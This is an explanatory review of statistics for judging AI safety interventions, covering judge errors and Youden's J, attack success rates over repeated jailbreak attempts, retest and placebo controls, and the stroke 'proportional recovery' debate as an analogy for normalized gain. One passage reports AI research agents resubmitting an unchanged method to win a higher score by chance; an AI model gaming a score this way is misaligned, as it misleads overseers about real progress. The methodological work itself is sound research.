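The study compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, using small versions of each. Every model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen. The study set aside questions at the floor or ceiling in both versions, which were 52.4% of the total for Llama and 67.4% for Qwen. Among the remaining Llama questions, 34% reliably improved and 28% reliably deteriorated. For Qwen, the figures were 47% and 39%. Average accuracy rose only slightly because the gains and losses mostly cancelled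 out. A safety prompt could likewise improve a model's responses to many test prompts and worsen its responses to nearly as many, while the refusal rate barely changes.

The exact percentages may be unreliable because the index uses the same error for every question. That error is small because the models answered most questions either correctly every time or wrongly every time, so two extra correct answers out of ten were enough to count as a reliable improvement. But if both versions answer a question correctly half the time, their scores will differ by at least two about 50% of the time by chance alone. The study reports even more change overall when it uses separate errors for different levels of difficulty, but this is probably because those errors are smaller for very easy and very hard questions.

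The Llama counts also conflict. The study reports reliable change in 21.3% of all 2,000 questions, or 426, but its percentages for the smaller set imply 591. Many of the changes must still be real, because chance produces a shift of 50 points or more at most 4% of the time, and the median shift among the reliably changed questions was 50 points for Llama and 90 for Qwen.

To compare the counts with chance, the study shuffled the version labels 1,000 times. In 95% of the shuffles, Llama had at most 229 improvements and Qwen had at most 299, and the limits for deteriorations were the same. The actual counts were 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations for Llama, and 306 and 254 for Qwen, so only Qwen's deteriorations were within the limit.

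This null probably doesn't test for sampling noise. Its limits nearly match those from tossing a coin for the direction of each changed question, with 426 changes for Llama and 560 for Qwen. That suggests each shuffle swapped all ten answers to a question together, which keeps the number of changed questions fixed and tests only whether one direction is more common. It also suggests the Llama comparison used a limit based on 426 changes to judge counts that add up to 591. A better null would randomly divide the 20 answers to each question into two new sets of ten, much as Vero and Torres did with their recordings.

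The direction of change depended heavily on the starting score. Among Llama questions with a starting accuracy of 20% or less, 163 improved and none got worse. Among those at 80% or more, 105 got worse and none improved. The study attributes this to regression toward the middle, since scores near either end of the scale can only move inward. The exclusions strengthen the pattern because a question that the old version always got wrong stayed in the analysis only if the new version got it right at least once, so every such question had to show a gain. Neither effect explains the opposite changes in physics and law in the two model families.

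For Llama, comparing single answers at temperature zero missed 179 of the 425 questions whose answers reliably changed. It also flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of those showed no reliable change. The study recommends at least three answers per question, the same minimum Larsen recommends for refusals.

### Which noise the two arms share

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from the choice of questions from the noise in generating answers. Using the same prompts in both arms cancels much of the noise from the choice of questions, but not the random variation in the answers, because each arm generates new ones. With n prompts and K answers to each prompt in each arm,

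variance of the change = [V + (a₀ + a₁)/K] / n.

V is the variance of the true change across prompts, and a₀ and a₁ are the averages of θ(1 − θ) without and with the intervention. If the intervention raises the refusal probability from 0.8 to 0.9 on each of 100 prompts, V is zero, and the standard error of the change is 5 points with one answer per prompt and 2.2 points with five.

Wang compared many pairs of models on tests with correct answers and found that, when both models answer the same questions, random variation in the answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, giving both models the same problems and averaging many answers to each reduces the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Repeated sampling may help less with refusals if most prompts are as stable as Larsen found, in which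 case adding prompts is better.

Lowering the temperature does not replace repeated runs. On another programming test, Wang found about the same total noise at a temperature of 0.2 as at 0.8, but at 0.2 more of it came from the choice of questions. A rerun at low temperature can therefore give nearly the same score and make a result look more certain than it is.

Judge errors cancel only partly between the two arms. If a model gives nearly the same answer in both, the judge will probably make the same mistake twice, but its mistakes can differ when the answers do. Even a judge with identical error rates in both arms distorts the measured size of the change.

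### How judge errors shrink a change

For a judge that looks for harmful answers, sensitivity (Se) is the share of harmful answers that it labels harmful. Specificity (Sp) is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmless. If the true attack success rate is p, the observed rate q includes the harmful answers that the judge catches and the harmless ones that it wrongly flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula:

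q = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p) = (Se + Sp − 1) × p + (1 − Sp).

The last term is the same in both arms if the judge's error rates stay the same, so it disappears when the baseline is subtracted:

q₁ − q₀ = (Se + Sp − 1)(p₁ − p₀).

The observed change is therefore the true change multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, J is 0.7. If an intervention cuts the true attack success rate from 40% to 15%, the observed rate falls from 48% to 30.5%, so a 25-point improvement looks like 17.5 points.

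If J is the same for every model, all the changes shrink by the same proportion and keep their order. If J differs between models, equal benefits look unequal. In this example, the intervention halves the true rate on both models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's sensitivity | 95% | 80% |
| Judge's specificity | 90% | 70% |
| Youden's J | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| True attack success rate | 40% → 20% | 40% → 20% |
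| Observed attack success rate | 44% → 27% | 50% → 40% |
| Observed change | −17 points | −10 points |

Model B looks less safe at the start and less responsive to the intervention, although the two models are identical in both respects.

The choice of judge affects some models' scores more than others. Larsen used two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which agreed on 89% of the answers from two of the models. But replacing the first judge with the second lowered Llama 3.1 8B's measured refusal rate from 83.1% to 79.3% and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 90.8% to 81.3%. The gap between the models shrank from 7.7 points to 2.

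Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on more than 5 million answers and found that the judges' disagreement about attack success varied by up to 24% across models. They also re-examined published results on 313 harmful prompts. An automated judge rated OpenAI's o1 safe on 87.5% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 78.9%, a highly statistically significant difference. Human reviewers rated the models safe on 92% and 90%, a difference easily explained by chance.

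*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels and found that the same judge's accuracy varied with the model and the attack. The audit covered only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so its very low accuracy figures do not apply to ordinary answers. The audit is still evidence that a judge validated on one model may do worse on another.

An intervention can also change the judge's error rates by changing how a model writes. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that a change in style alone could raise a judge's false negative rate, the share of harmful answers it misses, by up to 24 percentage points. If a safety prompt caused a 24-point increase but left the true attack success rate at 40%, the observed rate would fall by 9.6 points.

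Apologies in a model's answer can bias the judge, and safety prompts tend to produce more of them. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judge models and found that apologetic wording could shift their preferences about which answer was safer by up to 98%. Using a panel of judges reduced the effect but did not remove it.

Judge errors are particularly common among failed prompts. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts and the judge mistakes 5% of refusals for harmful answers. The list of failures will then contain about five real failures and five mislabeled refusals. If the judge labels those five refusals correctly in a new run, the intervention will appear to have fixed them.

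### Correcting for the judge

If sensitivity and specificity are known, the formula can be turned around to recover the true rate:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's false positive and false negative rates from human-labelled answers, and provides a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. For a change score, the correction is to divide the observed change by J, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates, as long as those rates are the same in both arms.

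A judge's J can differ between models, so a single estimate used for all of them may produce wrong comparisons. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) demonstrates this using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's uncorrected labels put it 12.7 points behind. That judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both models with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind. A different method, which used separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 14 points.

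Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, both with confidence intervals. A low J or a clear difference between models is a reason to weaken the conclusion rather than to look for the correction that gives the best result. Researchers comparing safety interventions should also check J in each arm.

Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. If half of them are harmful and the judge labels 90% of each kind correctly, J is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.06. A sample of this size is enough to discover that a judge fails badly on one model, but not to detect small differences.

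### When attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The first is conceptual coherence, which means it must make sense to compare the true rates that the observed ones estimate. The second is measurement validity, which means the observed rates must measure those true rates accurately. To make the true rate precise, they ask researchers to specify what counts as success, which harmful requests are of interest, what the attacker can do, and how they combine several attempts into one result.

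An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts per prompt. In one published comparison, an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of prompts and a rival called GCG on 31%. Generation Exploitation was scored on the most promising of 392 answers to each prompt, and GCG on a single answer. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also asked Llama 2 7B Chat 160 supposedly harmful questions with no jailbreak. With 50 answers per question at a high temperature, at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the questions. An earlier study that used one answer per question had reported 31%.

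Repeated attempts can also make equal benefits look unequal. Suppose a defence halves the chance of success on each attempt, from 2% to 1% on one model and from 0.2% to 0.1% on another. If the attacker gets 392 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from nearly 100% to 98% on the first model and from 54% to 32% on the second. The defence seems almost useless on the more vulnerable model, although it halves the success rate per attempt on both.

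Validity can fail because of the prompts as well as the judge. The 160 questions included ten about political activities that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answers such questions may get a poor safety score without being unsafe, and a prompt that makes it refuse them may only increase over-refusal.

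They give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on each, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on them, so the observed rates are 46% and 60%. The first system therefore looks safer when it isn't. The judge's J is 0.6 on both systems, however, so it would shrink the measured effect of an intervention by the same factor on each. An equal J is enough for comparing changes in attack success rate across systems, but comparing the rates themselves requires equal sensitivity and specificity.

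### Controls for a retest

The simplest protection against selection is a separate baseline run. A researcher uses one run to find the failed prompts, then runs them again with and without the intervention. In the opening example, the model would refuse about 16 of the 20 failed prompts in the new baseline. If it refuses 18 with a safety prompt, the estimated benefit is 10 percentage points instead of 90, and with so few prompts a difference of two could easily be chance. The prompts that the model originally passed also need a retest, because the intervention may cause it to fail some of them.

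Choosing the best of several interventions requires the same separation. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied systems that repeatedly write four new versions of an instruction and use a small test to choose between them. Luck inflates the winner's score on that test. The study used 600 separate questions to measure how much of the winner's advantage was real, and found that the advantage was smaller than on the small test by about the amount expected from noise.

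Rerunning the baseline does not show which part of an intervention works. Adding a safety prompt also makes the system prompt longer, and models react to the added length. *OffTopicEval* (2025) added the eight paragraphs of a system prompt one at a time and measured how often models refused questions outside their assigned topic. These refusal rates changed much more than accuracy on permitted questions. Because each paragraph also added content, the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the instructions. A placebo arm can separate them by using a system prompt of similar length and style with no safety instructions.

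Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave AI judges of research proposals either relevant facts or, as a placebo, a matched set of irrelevant ones. The irrelevant facts moved one judge's scores at least as much as the relevant ones, so the format of the added text seemed to matter more than its content. Zhang and Yang say they would have overclaimed three of their effects without placebo arms. They also found that one updated judge gave 93% of proposals the same score, which is a good reason to use the same version of a judge in every arm.

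A placebo can also test the safety judge. To check whether longer refusals get better scores just for being long, *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) paired each harmful prompt with either a short refusal or a padded one that added no content, and gave both to the same judge. Among the model's real refusals, longer ones tended to get slightly worse safety scores, so length did not seem to explain the reported gains.

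Some interventions act only after a failure, for example by asking the model to reconsider a harmful answer. Testing them requires a control arm in which the model answers again without the intervention. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026), when small models answered questions wrongly, they wrote hints with the correct answer in view and then tried again. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points over the first attempt. The models retried only the questions they had missed, so chance could raise the score but not lower it.

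In *Beyond the Mean*, Llama 3 had an accuracy of 37% and a single-answer reliability of 0.78, so retrying every wrong answer without hints would raise its accuracy by about 5 points (0.37 × 0.63 × 0.22). The same calculation gives only 1 point for Qwen 3, which was more consistent. The models and questions differ from those of Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, but the comparison suggests their hints may have contributed very little. That would strengthen their conclusion that small models are poor at correcting themselves.

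Other studies found that retries account for much of what looks like self-correction. In *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (2024), a plain retry significantly improved every model tested, although reflections with more information improved them further. *Are Retrials All You Need?* (Potamitis, 2025) found that simple retries often beat more elaborate methods. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) concludes that, on tasks with objective answers, asking a model to revise its work has much the same effect as generating a new answer. If a safety method that asks a model to reconsider does no better than a plain retry, its gain comes from the extra attempt.

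## Stroke recovery and the share of the gap closed

More prompts reduce sampling noise and better judges reduce labelling errors, but a refusal rate still cannot exceed 100%. Low baselines and large gains therefore tend to go together even when the data contain no noise. Stroke researchers have argued about this problem for years, because a simple rule seemed to predict recovery almost perfectly and critics suspected that the limits of the measurement scale explained much of the rule's success.

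### The 70% rule

Many strokes weaken one arm. Researchers usually measure the damage with the upper-limb part of the Fugl-Meyer scale. *Multivariate analysis of the Fugl-Meyer outcome measures* explains that this part has 33 items, each scored 0, 1 or 2, so the maximum is 66 points.

Chong, Wang and Stinear (2023), in *Proportional Recovery After Stroke*, trace the rule to a 2008 study by Prabhakaran and colleagues. Of the factors examined, a patient's initial impairment had the strongest correlation with recovery at three and six months, and most patients regained about 70% of what they had lost:

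recovery = 0.7 × (66 − initial score).

A patient who starts at 26 has lost 40 points and should regain 28. A patient who starts at 56 has lost 10 and should regain 7. The first patient gains four times as much but still ends up lower, at 54 compared with 63.

Some patients with severe impairments recovered far less than 70%. Researchers called them non-fitters and left them out when they estimated the rule. *Recovery after stroke* (Hope, Friston and colleagues, 2018) lists five studies from 2015 onwards, with more than 500 patients, that reported much the same percentage. Other studies found similar patterns for leg movement, attention and language, and in rats. In one of the five, Winters and colleagues set aside 65 non-fitters and reported that the initial score explained 94% of the variance in recovery among the other 146 patients. Human behaviour is almost never that predictable. If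 the figure is right, therapy can make little difference to these patients, because the initial damage largely determines how well they end up.

### A correlation that almost any outcome would produce

Hope and colleagues argued that such figures say little about how predictable recovery is. Let r be the correlation between patients' initial and final scores, and let q be the spread ratio, which is the standard deviation of the final scores divided by that of the initial scores. Then

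correlation of baseline and change = (q·r − 1) / √(1 + q² − 2q·r).

With q = 1 and r = 0, the formula gives −0.71, the familiar result for two columns of random numbers. As q shrinks, the correlation approaches −1 whatever the value of r, because the final scores hardly vary and the change is little more than the baseline with its sign reversed.

If every patient regains exactly 70% of the loss, the spread ratio is 0.3. Shuffling the final scores among the patients then removes any relation between initial and final scores, but the correlation between baseline and change only weakens from −1 to −0.96. Hope and colleagues estimated a spread ratio of about 0.16 in the data from Winters and colleagues. With a ratio that small, the correlation would have been at least as strong as the reported −0.97 even if initial scores had been unrelated to final ones.

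A low spread ratio can occur without proportional recovery. Hope and colleagues simulated patients with initial scores spread evenly from 0 to 65, gave each of them the same 33-point recovery, and capped the final scores at 66. The correlation between baseline and change was −0.90, and a straight line fitted to these patients would suggest that they regain 50% of their lost function. A safety prompt that raised every model's score by the same number of points, as far as the scale allowed, would also falsely appear to close a fixed share of each model's gap.

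Leaving out patients who don't fit the rule makes it look better without improving its predictions. Hope and colleagues found one study, by Zarahn and colleagues, that had published scores for each of its 30 patients. Across all 30, the initial score had a correlation of −0.49 with the change in score and 0.80 with the final score. Without seven patients who didn't fit the rule, the correlation with the change strengthened to −0.95, while the correlation with the final score fell to 0.75.

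The two correlations describe the same predictions. Doctors already know the initial score, so predicting the change is the same task as predicting the final score, with the same errors in points. The share of variance explained can still differ, because it compares those errors with the spread of the predicted quantity. Among Zarahn's remaining patients, the changes varied much more than the final scores, so the same predictions explained a larger share of the variance in the changes.

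In another critique published the same day, *Taking Proportional Out of Stroke Recovery*, Hawe, Scott and Dukelow (2018) simulated patients whose final score was a random number between their initial score and 66. Such patients regain half of what they lost on average, so the slope of recovery against initial impairment is 0.5. In *Statistical considerations for drawing conclusions about recovery*, Lohse, Hawe and colleagues (2020) pooled data on 373 real patients from earlier studies and found a slope of 0.42 with the non-fitters and 0.76 without them. When they simulated random recovery and removed non-fitters using a standard clustering method, the remaining patients seemed to follow the rule about as well as real ones. An AI researcher who drops the models that "did not respond" to an intervention could easily find an equally neat relation among the rest.

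Neither group proved the rule false. Hope and colleagues say that the published correlations fail to show the rule is right, but they do not claim it is wrong. They also found a study of 76 patients in which the spread ratio was 1.2 and the correlation between initial and final scores was about 0.8. With those values, the formula gives a correlation of −0.05 between baseline and change, which fits equal recovery for everyone better than proportional recovery.

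### What the defenders showed

Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, treat a low spread ratio as evidence in its own right. If coupling alone links baseline and change, the scores should be as spread out at the end as at the beginning, which is the idea behind Oldham's test. In three sets of patients, excluding non-fitters, the spread ratios were 0.62, 0.36 and 0.26, with confidence intervals all well below 1, so the patients' scores did move closer together.

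The ceiling could still be responsible, so Goldsmith and colleagues compared several models of recovery. They fitted each model to 80% of the patients, predicted the final scores of the other 20%, and repeated this 1,000 times with different random splits. The model in which all patients gain the same number of points, unless they reach the ceiling, predicted scores less accurately than the competing models. The 70% rule, with its percentage estimated from the data, did about as well as more flexible curves and seemed to do best in two of the three datasets.

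This is the strongest evidence for the rule, but its figures are much lower. The rule explained 55%, 56% and 35% of the variance in final scores. The 35% is for a slightly enlarged version of the Winters data, where the initial score had supposedly explained 94% of the variance in recovery.

In the published peer reviews, Howard Bowman, who co-wrote the critique with Hope, at first objected that constant recovery with a ceiling could produce the same correlations and spread ratios. After a revision, a reviewer who was evidently Bowman wrote that the paper had ["convincingly countered"](*Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*) this objection.

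The reviewer still thought the effect was much weaker than earlier studies had claimed, and pointed out that the rule's prediction errors overlapped heavily with those of the flexible curves.

Goldsmith and colleagues also tested whether random recovery could explain the two groups, since a clustering method will split even random data in two if set to do so. The patients in the Winters data formed much more distinct groups than random recovery would produce (p < 0.001). Doctors can also identify most non-fitters without looking at their recovery. Chong and colleagues describe studies that stimulated the brain magnetically and checked whether the arm muscles responded, which separated fitters from non-fitters with 85% and 91% accuracy. Because this test is done at the start, it avoids the circularity of sorting patients by how well they recovered.

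Chong and colleagues went further and argued that most of the supposed artifacts are not artifacts. They say that coupling is only a matter of notation if measurements are perfect. The slope of recovery on impairment and the slope of final on initial scores always add to 1, so "patients regain 70% of the loss" and "each extra point at the start is worth 0.3 points at the end" describe the same line. They accept that noise in the baseline creates a spurious correlation but expect it to be small for stroke scores. In their simulation of recovery unrelated to the baseline, the spurious correlation reached −0.2 when the range of the noise was half that of the true scores. This expectation does not carry over to safety tests of similar models on 100 prompts, where noise can easily make up half of the variance between baselines.

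Chong and colleagues argue that people rarely recover more than they lost. A mildly impaired patient has little to regain, so a small gain reflects the patient's condition as well as the scale's ceiling. This is a good reason to doubt constant recovery in stroke, but they acknowledge that patients who score a perfect 66 may still have impairments that the scale misses. Refusal rates also have both a real limit and a measurement limit. No model can refuse more than all harmful prompts, but a model that refuses every prompt in an easy test may still fail against harder attacks, and the test would miss any improvement there.

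### The same measure in AI research

Dividing both sides of the 70% rule by the points a patient has lost gives recovery / (66 − initial score) = 0.7. This ratio of the change score to the headroom is called the normalized gain, or Hake's gain, after its use in physics teaching. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, describe it as a standard measure in education research. The 70% rule therefore means that patients have the same normalized gain on average, wherever they start.

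Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, use the same measure under the name "closed fraction":

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

The optimum is 1, so a closed fraction of 0 means no change and 1 means a perfect score. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks, in small open models. Each kind had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n values) of the closed fractions.

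The geometric mean rewards even progress across benchmarks. Closing 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks gives an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. If one benchmark stays at or below its baseline, the overall score is zero. Chen and colleagues chose this rule to stop agents from improving one benchmark and neglecting the others.

Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. These figures are somewhat too high because each comes from the best of roughly 150 methods. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and Chen and colleagues excluded the runs in which they caught this. The top methods also beat the untrained models on separate benchmarks that the agents had never seen, so the improvements were not just luck.

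### Corrections and corruptions

A normalized gain looks like the share of failures that an intervention fixes. It has that meaning only if the intervention never spoils a success. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, separates the two effects. Let p be the baseline success rate, c the share of failures that the intervention corrects, and s the share of successes that it spoils. For harmful prompts, a success is a refusal. Then

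change = c(1 − p) − s·p

normalized gain = c − s·p/(1 − p).

The table shows an intervention that corrects half of all failures and spoils 2% of successes on every model.

| Baseline | Corrected, per 100 prompts | Spoiled, per 100 prompts | Change | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 1 | +24 points | 0.48 |
| 80% | 10 | 1.6 | +8.4 points | 0.42 |
| 90% | 5 | 1.8 | +3.2 points | 0.32 |
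| 95% | 2.5 | 1.9 | +0.6 points | 0.12 |
| 98% | 1 | 2 | −1 point | −0.48 |

Raising the baseline from 50% to 95% shrinks the raw change by a factor of 40 and the normalized gain by a factor of four, even though the intervention treats individual prompts the same way. If c is the share of failures the intervention corrects and s is the share of successes it spoils, it breaks even at a baseline of c/(c + s), or about 96% here, and does net harm above that. Normalizing removes the effect of headroom on corrections but magnifies the effect of spoiled successes. At a baseline of 95% there are 19 successes for each failure, so spoiling 1% of successes lowers the normalized gain by 0.19.

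The formula also gives a null value for the slope between baseline and change. If c and s are the same for every model, the change is c − (c + s)p, a straight line in p with slope −(c + s). In this example, the slope is −0.52 even with no noise and no difference in how the intervention works.

Headroom cannot explain every such pattern. In GuardianAgentBench, safety instructions raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 5.5 points, a normalized gain of 0.15. If they had closed the same share of the gap for Claude Opus 4.5, its score would have risen by 4 points instead of 0.4. Headroom therefore accounts for only about 1.5 points of the 5.1-point difference between the two gains. The rest must come from noise, successes that the instructions turned into failures, or a real difference in how well the instructions work on the two models.

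Reitich's main example shows that a net change in accuracy can conceal changes in both directions. Llama 3.2 and Mistral answered the same 500 arithmetic problems, first alone and then with the other model's worked solution in view. After seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. After seeing Llama's solutions, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed only 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

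Help hurt Llama and benefited Mistral because Llama received worse help, not because their baselines differed. With Mistral's correction and corruption rates, Llama would have gained about 8 points even from its high baseline.

Researchers can rarely tell from averages alone how often an intervention corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Reitich re-examines an earlier test in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 maths problems and the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 could have corrected anywhere from none to all nine of its wrong answers, so it must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones. Researchers therefore need to record the result for each prompt in both arms.

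They also need a control, since a plain rerun fixes some failures and causes new ones by chance. Reitich avoided this in the arithmetic test by making the models' answers deterministic. In a programming test, a model revised 357 working programs and broke 28 of them. When it was also given material from another model, it broke 100, so the extra material accounts for about 72 of the failures.

### Why the remaining failures may be harder

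Similarly, *Breaking Proportional Recovery After Stroke* (Senesh and Reinkensmeyer, 2019) shows that the slope of the stroke rule is the average probability of later scoring on the test items a patient could not do at first, which is essentially a correction rate. The rule fails when many of the remaining items are especially hard for a patient. Patients who did not fit the rule were least likely to regain items that involved wrist and hand dexterity, touching the nose with a finger, or raising the arm without bending the elbow.

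The same problem may arise with a strong language model. If it already refuses all the obviously harmful requests, its few failures are probably on the most deceptive ones, and a safety prompt may correct fewer of them. Its normalized gain would be lower than a weak model's, even if the prompt worked equally well on any given request. Reitich found that predictions based on average correction and corruption rates could be wrong when the mix of easy and hard problems changed, and that separate rates for each level of difficulty reduced the error. For safety interventions, one option is to compare correction rates on prompts that both models failed in a separate baseline run.

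### Small denominators

Normalized gains become unstable near the ceiling because the headroom in the denominator is small. If an intervention has no effect and each arm uses n separate prompts, the standard error of the normalized gain is roughly

√( 2p / (n(1 − p)) ).

If an intervention has no effect, the standard error of the share of the gap closed with 100 prompts in each arm is 0.14 at a baseline of 50% and 0.62 at 95%. A model at 95% could therefore appear to close half of the gap, or widen it by half, by chance. It would need 19 times as many prompts to match the precision at 50%.

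Errors in the normalized gain are also lopsided. The gain can't exceed 1, which a model reaches by moving from 98% to 100%, but a fall from 98% to 90% gives a gain of −4. Averaging many noisy gains therefore gives a result that is too low, and an intervention with no effect can seem to harm the safest models. For a model with a true refusal rate of 95% both with and without the intervention, tested on a separate set of 100 prompts each time, the average normalized gain is about −0.28. This leaves out the rare tests with a perfect baseline, where the ratio is undefined. At a true rate of 50%, the bias is only about −0.01.

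Geometric means can make the instability worse. Suppose a training method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks, and the third has 100 prompts and a baseline of 97%. If the trained model scores 99% on the third benchmark, the overall closed fraction is 0.75. If it does worse on just two of those prompts and scores 97%, the overall closed fraction is zero.

Researchers can also average normalized gains across models in two ways, which may give very different answers. Suppose one model improves from 50% to 75% and another falls from 98% to 97%. Their normalized gains are 0.5 and −0.5. The mean of ratios weights the models equally, so the one-point drop cancels the 25-point gain and the result is 0. The ratio of means divides the total change of 24 points by the total headroom of 52, which gives 0.46 because models with more headroom get more weight.

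The two ways of averaging also give different results in real data. *Predictive value of motor-evoked potentials for upper limb functional outcomes*, a stroke study, reports that patients whose arm muscles responded to brain stimulation regained an average of 78.6% of their lost function. Their mean score rose from 48.8 to 61, a gain equal to 71% of the average loss if the maximum score was 66. For patients without a response, the two figures are 43.7% and 33%. Averaging the patients' individual percentages gives the higher figure because patients who had lost less function tended to regain a larger share of it.

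For most safety comparisons, the ratio of means is the better summary because it is less sensitive to tiny denominators. But it can hide harm to the safest models, so researchers should also report each model's baseline and change. Gains at different baselines can also be compared in log-odds, which implies a different definition of equal benefit.

### When raw and normalized gains disagree

The choice of measure can reverse a result. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (Wu and Lim, 2026) studied unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of selected training data without retraining the whole model. It compared each unlearned model with a reference model never trained on those data. It gave both models a few of the deleted examples and measured how much probability each assigned to the right answers as it learned. Faster learning by the unlearned model could mean that traces of the data had survived.

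The unlearned version of Qwen3.5-9B started at 0.614 and the reference at 0.477. Averaged over the relearning period, the unlearned model gained about 0.05 less than the reference, but its normalized gain was about 0.10 higher. Gains of roughly 0.29 for the unlearned model and 0.34 for the reference would fit these figures, since they are 75% and 65% of each model's headroom. The unlearned model therefore seems to have relearned more slowly than the reference by raw gain, but faster by normalized gain.

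The data do not support a firm conclusion about which model relearned faster, though neither measure is wrong. Wu and Lim say the apparent advantage depends on the measure. They treat normalization as a secondary check and warn against relying on ratios with very small denominators. Their result for another model, Apertus-8B, is more convincing because its unlearned version started below the reference and gained more on both measures.

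A control group can help interpret normalized gains. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, asked whether training a model on its own correct answers especially helped with one weak type of programming task. To show this, the weak type had to close more of its gap than both an easy type and another type with a similarly low baseline. Likewise, a claim that an intervention especially suits one vulnerable model would be stronger if that model gained more than other equally vulnerable models.

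### Forecasts that start closer to the truth

Jenkins and Cardei apply the stroke critics' concern to language models that make forecasts. They gave seven models 40 yes-or-no questions from the prediction site Manifold, whose answers were already known, and supplied evidence in four stages, from none to a full briefing. For each question, they measured how quickly a model's forecast moved towards the truth as the evidence increased. A model that starts closer to the truth has less room to move, so ranking models by this slope can mislead.

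If forecasts never move away from the truth, the slope can be at most 0.4 times the headroom. A model that initially gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 can have a slope of at most 0.2 per stage, and one that starts at 0.8 can have a slope of at most 0.08. The slope is steepest when the forecast stays the same after the first piece of evidence and then jumps to certainty at the next stage.

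The limit does not by itself make models with worse starting forecasts improve more. In the original test, the models' slopes were only 27% to 41% of the maximum. Models with worse starting forecasts had steeper slopes on the Manifold questions and on a set about armed conflicts, but shallower slopes on a third set. With seven models, chance may explain some of this variation. Jenkins and Cardei registered nine predictions before testing the other two sets, and the three that failed all concerned the relation between starting forecasts and slopes.

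Jenkins and Cardei also tried the classical tests from medicine. The correlation between a model's starting point and its total change was −0.55, but Oldham's correlation was only −0.02. They interpret this as a sign of coupling, but their correction for noise suggests a different explanation. Measurement error made up 4.1% of the variance in starting points, and Blomqvist's correction barely changed the slope, from −0.58 to −0.56, so noise cannot have produced most of the relation. As with blood pressure, differences in response that are unrelated to the starting point could also keep Oldham's test from detecting a real relation. Seven models are too few to decide between chance and a real relation.

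Jenkins and Cardei tested whether forecasts that moved further towards the truth by the third stage had smaller errors at the end. The association was about three times as strong when the regression included each model's initial error on the question. Without that adjustment, the slopes had combined how well a model used evidence with how much room it had to improve.

The way the evidence was prepared mattered even more than the scale. In the original test, the AI that wrote the briefings had been given the answers and told not to reveal them. When Jenkins and Cardei repeated the test with a writer that had not been given the answers, the models' average movement towards the truth fell by 72%. The original writer may have favoured evidence for the right answer, or the blinded briefings may have been less informative. No adjustment for headroom would have revealed the problem, because the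 models started from almost the same point in both tests.

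## One correction method on nine agent configurations: how the scale changes the answer

The normalized gain is one way to put gains from different baselines on a common scale. Researchers can also compare percentage points, the share of failures that an intervention removes, or odds ratios, and which models appear to benefit most can depend on the measure. The AgentBoundary study of AI agents shows how much the choice matters. It applied one safety method to nine models, and each score is based on about 1,000 tasks, enough to keep sampling noise small.

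### Correcting an agent's next thought

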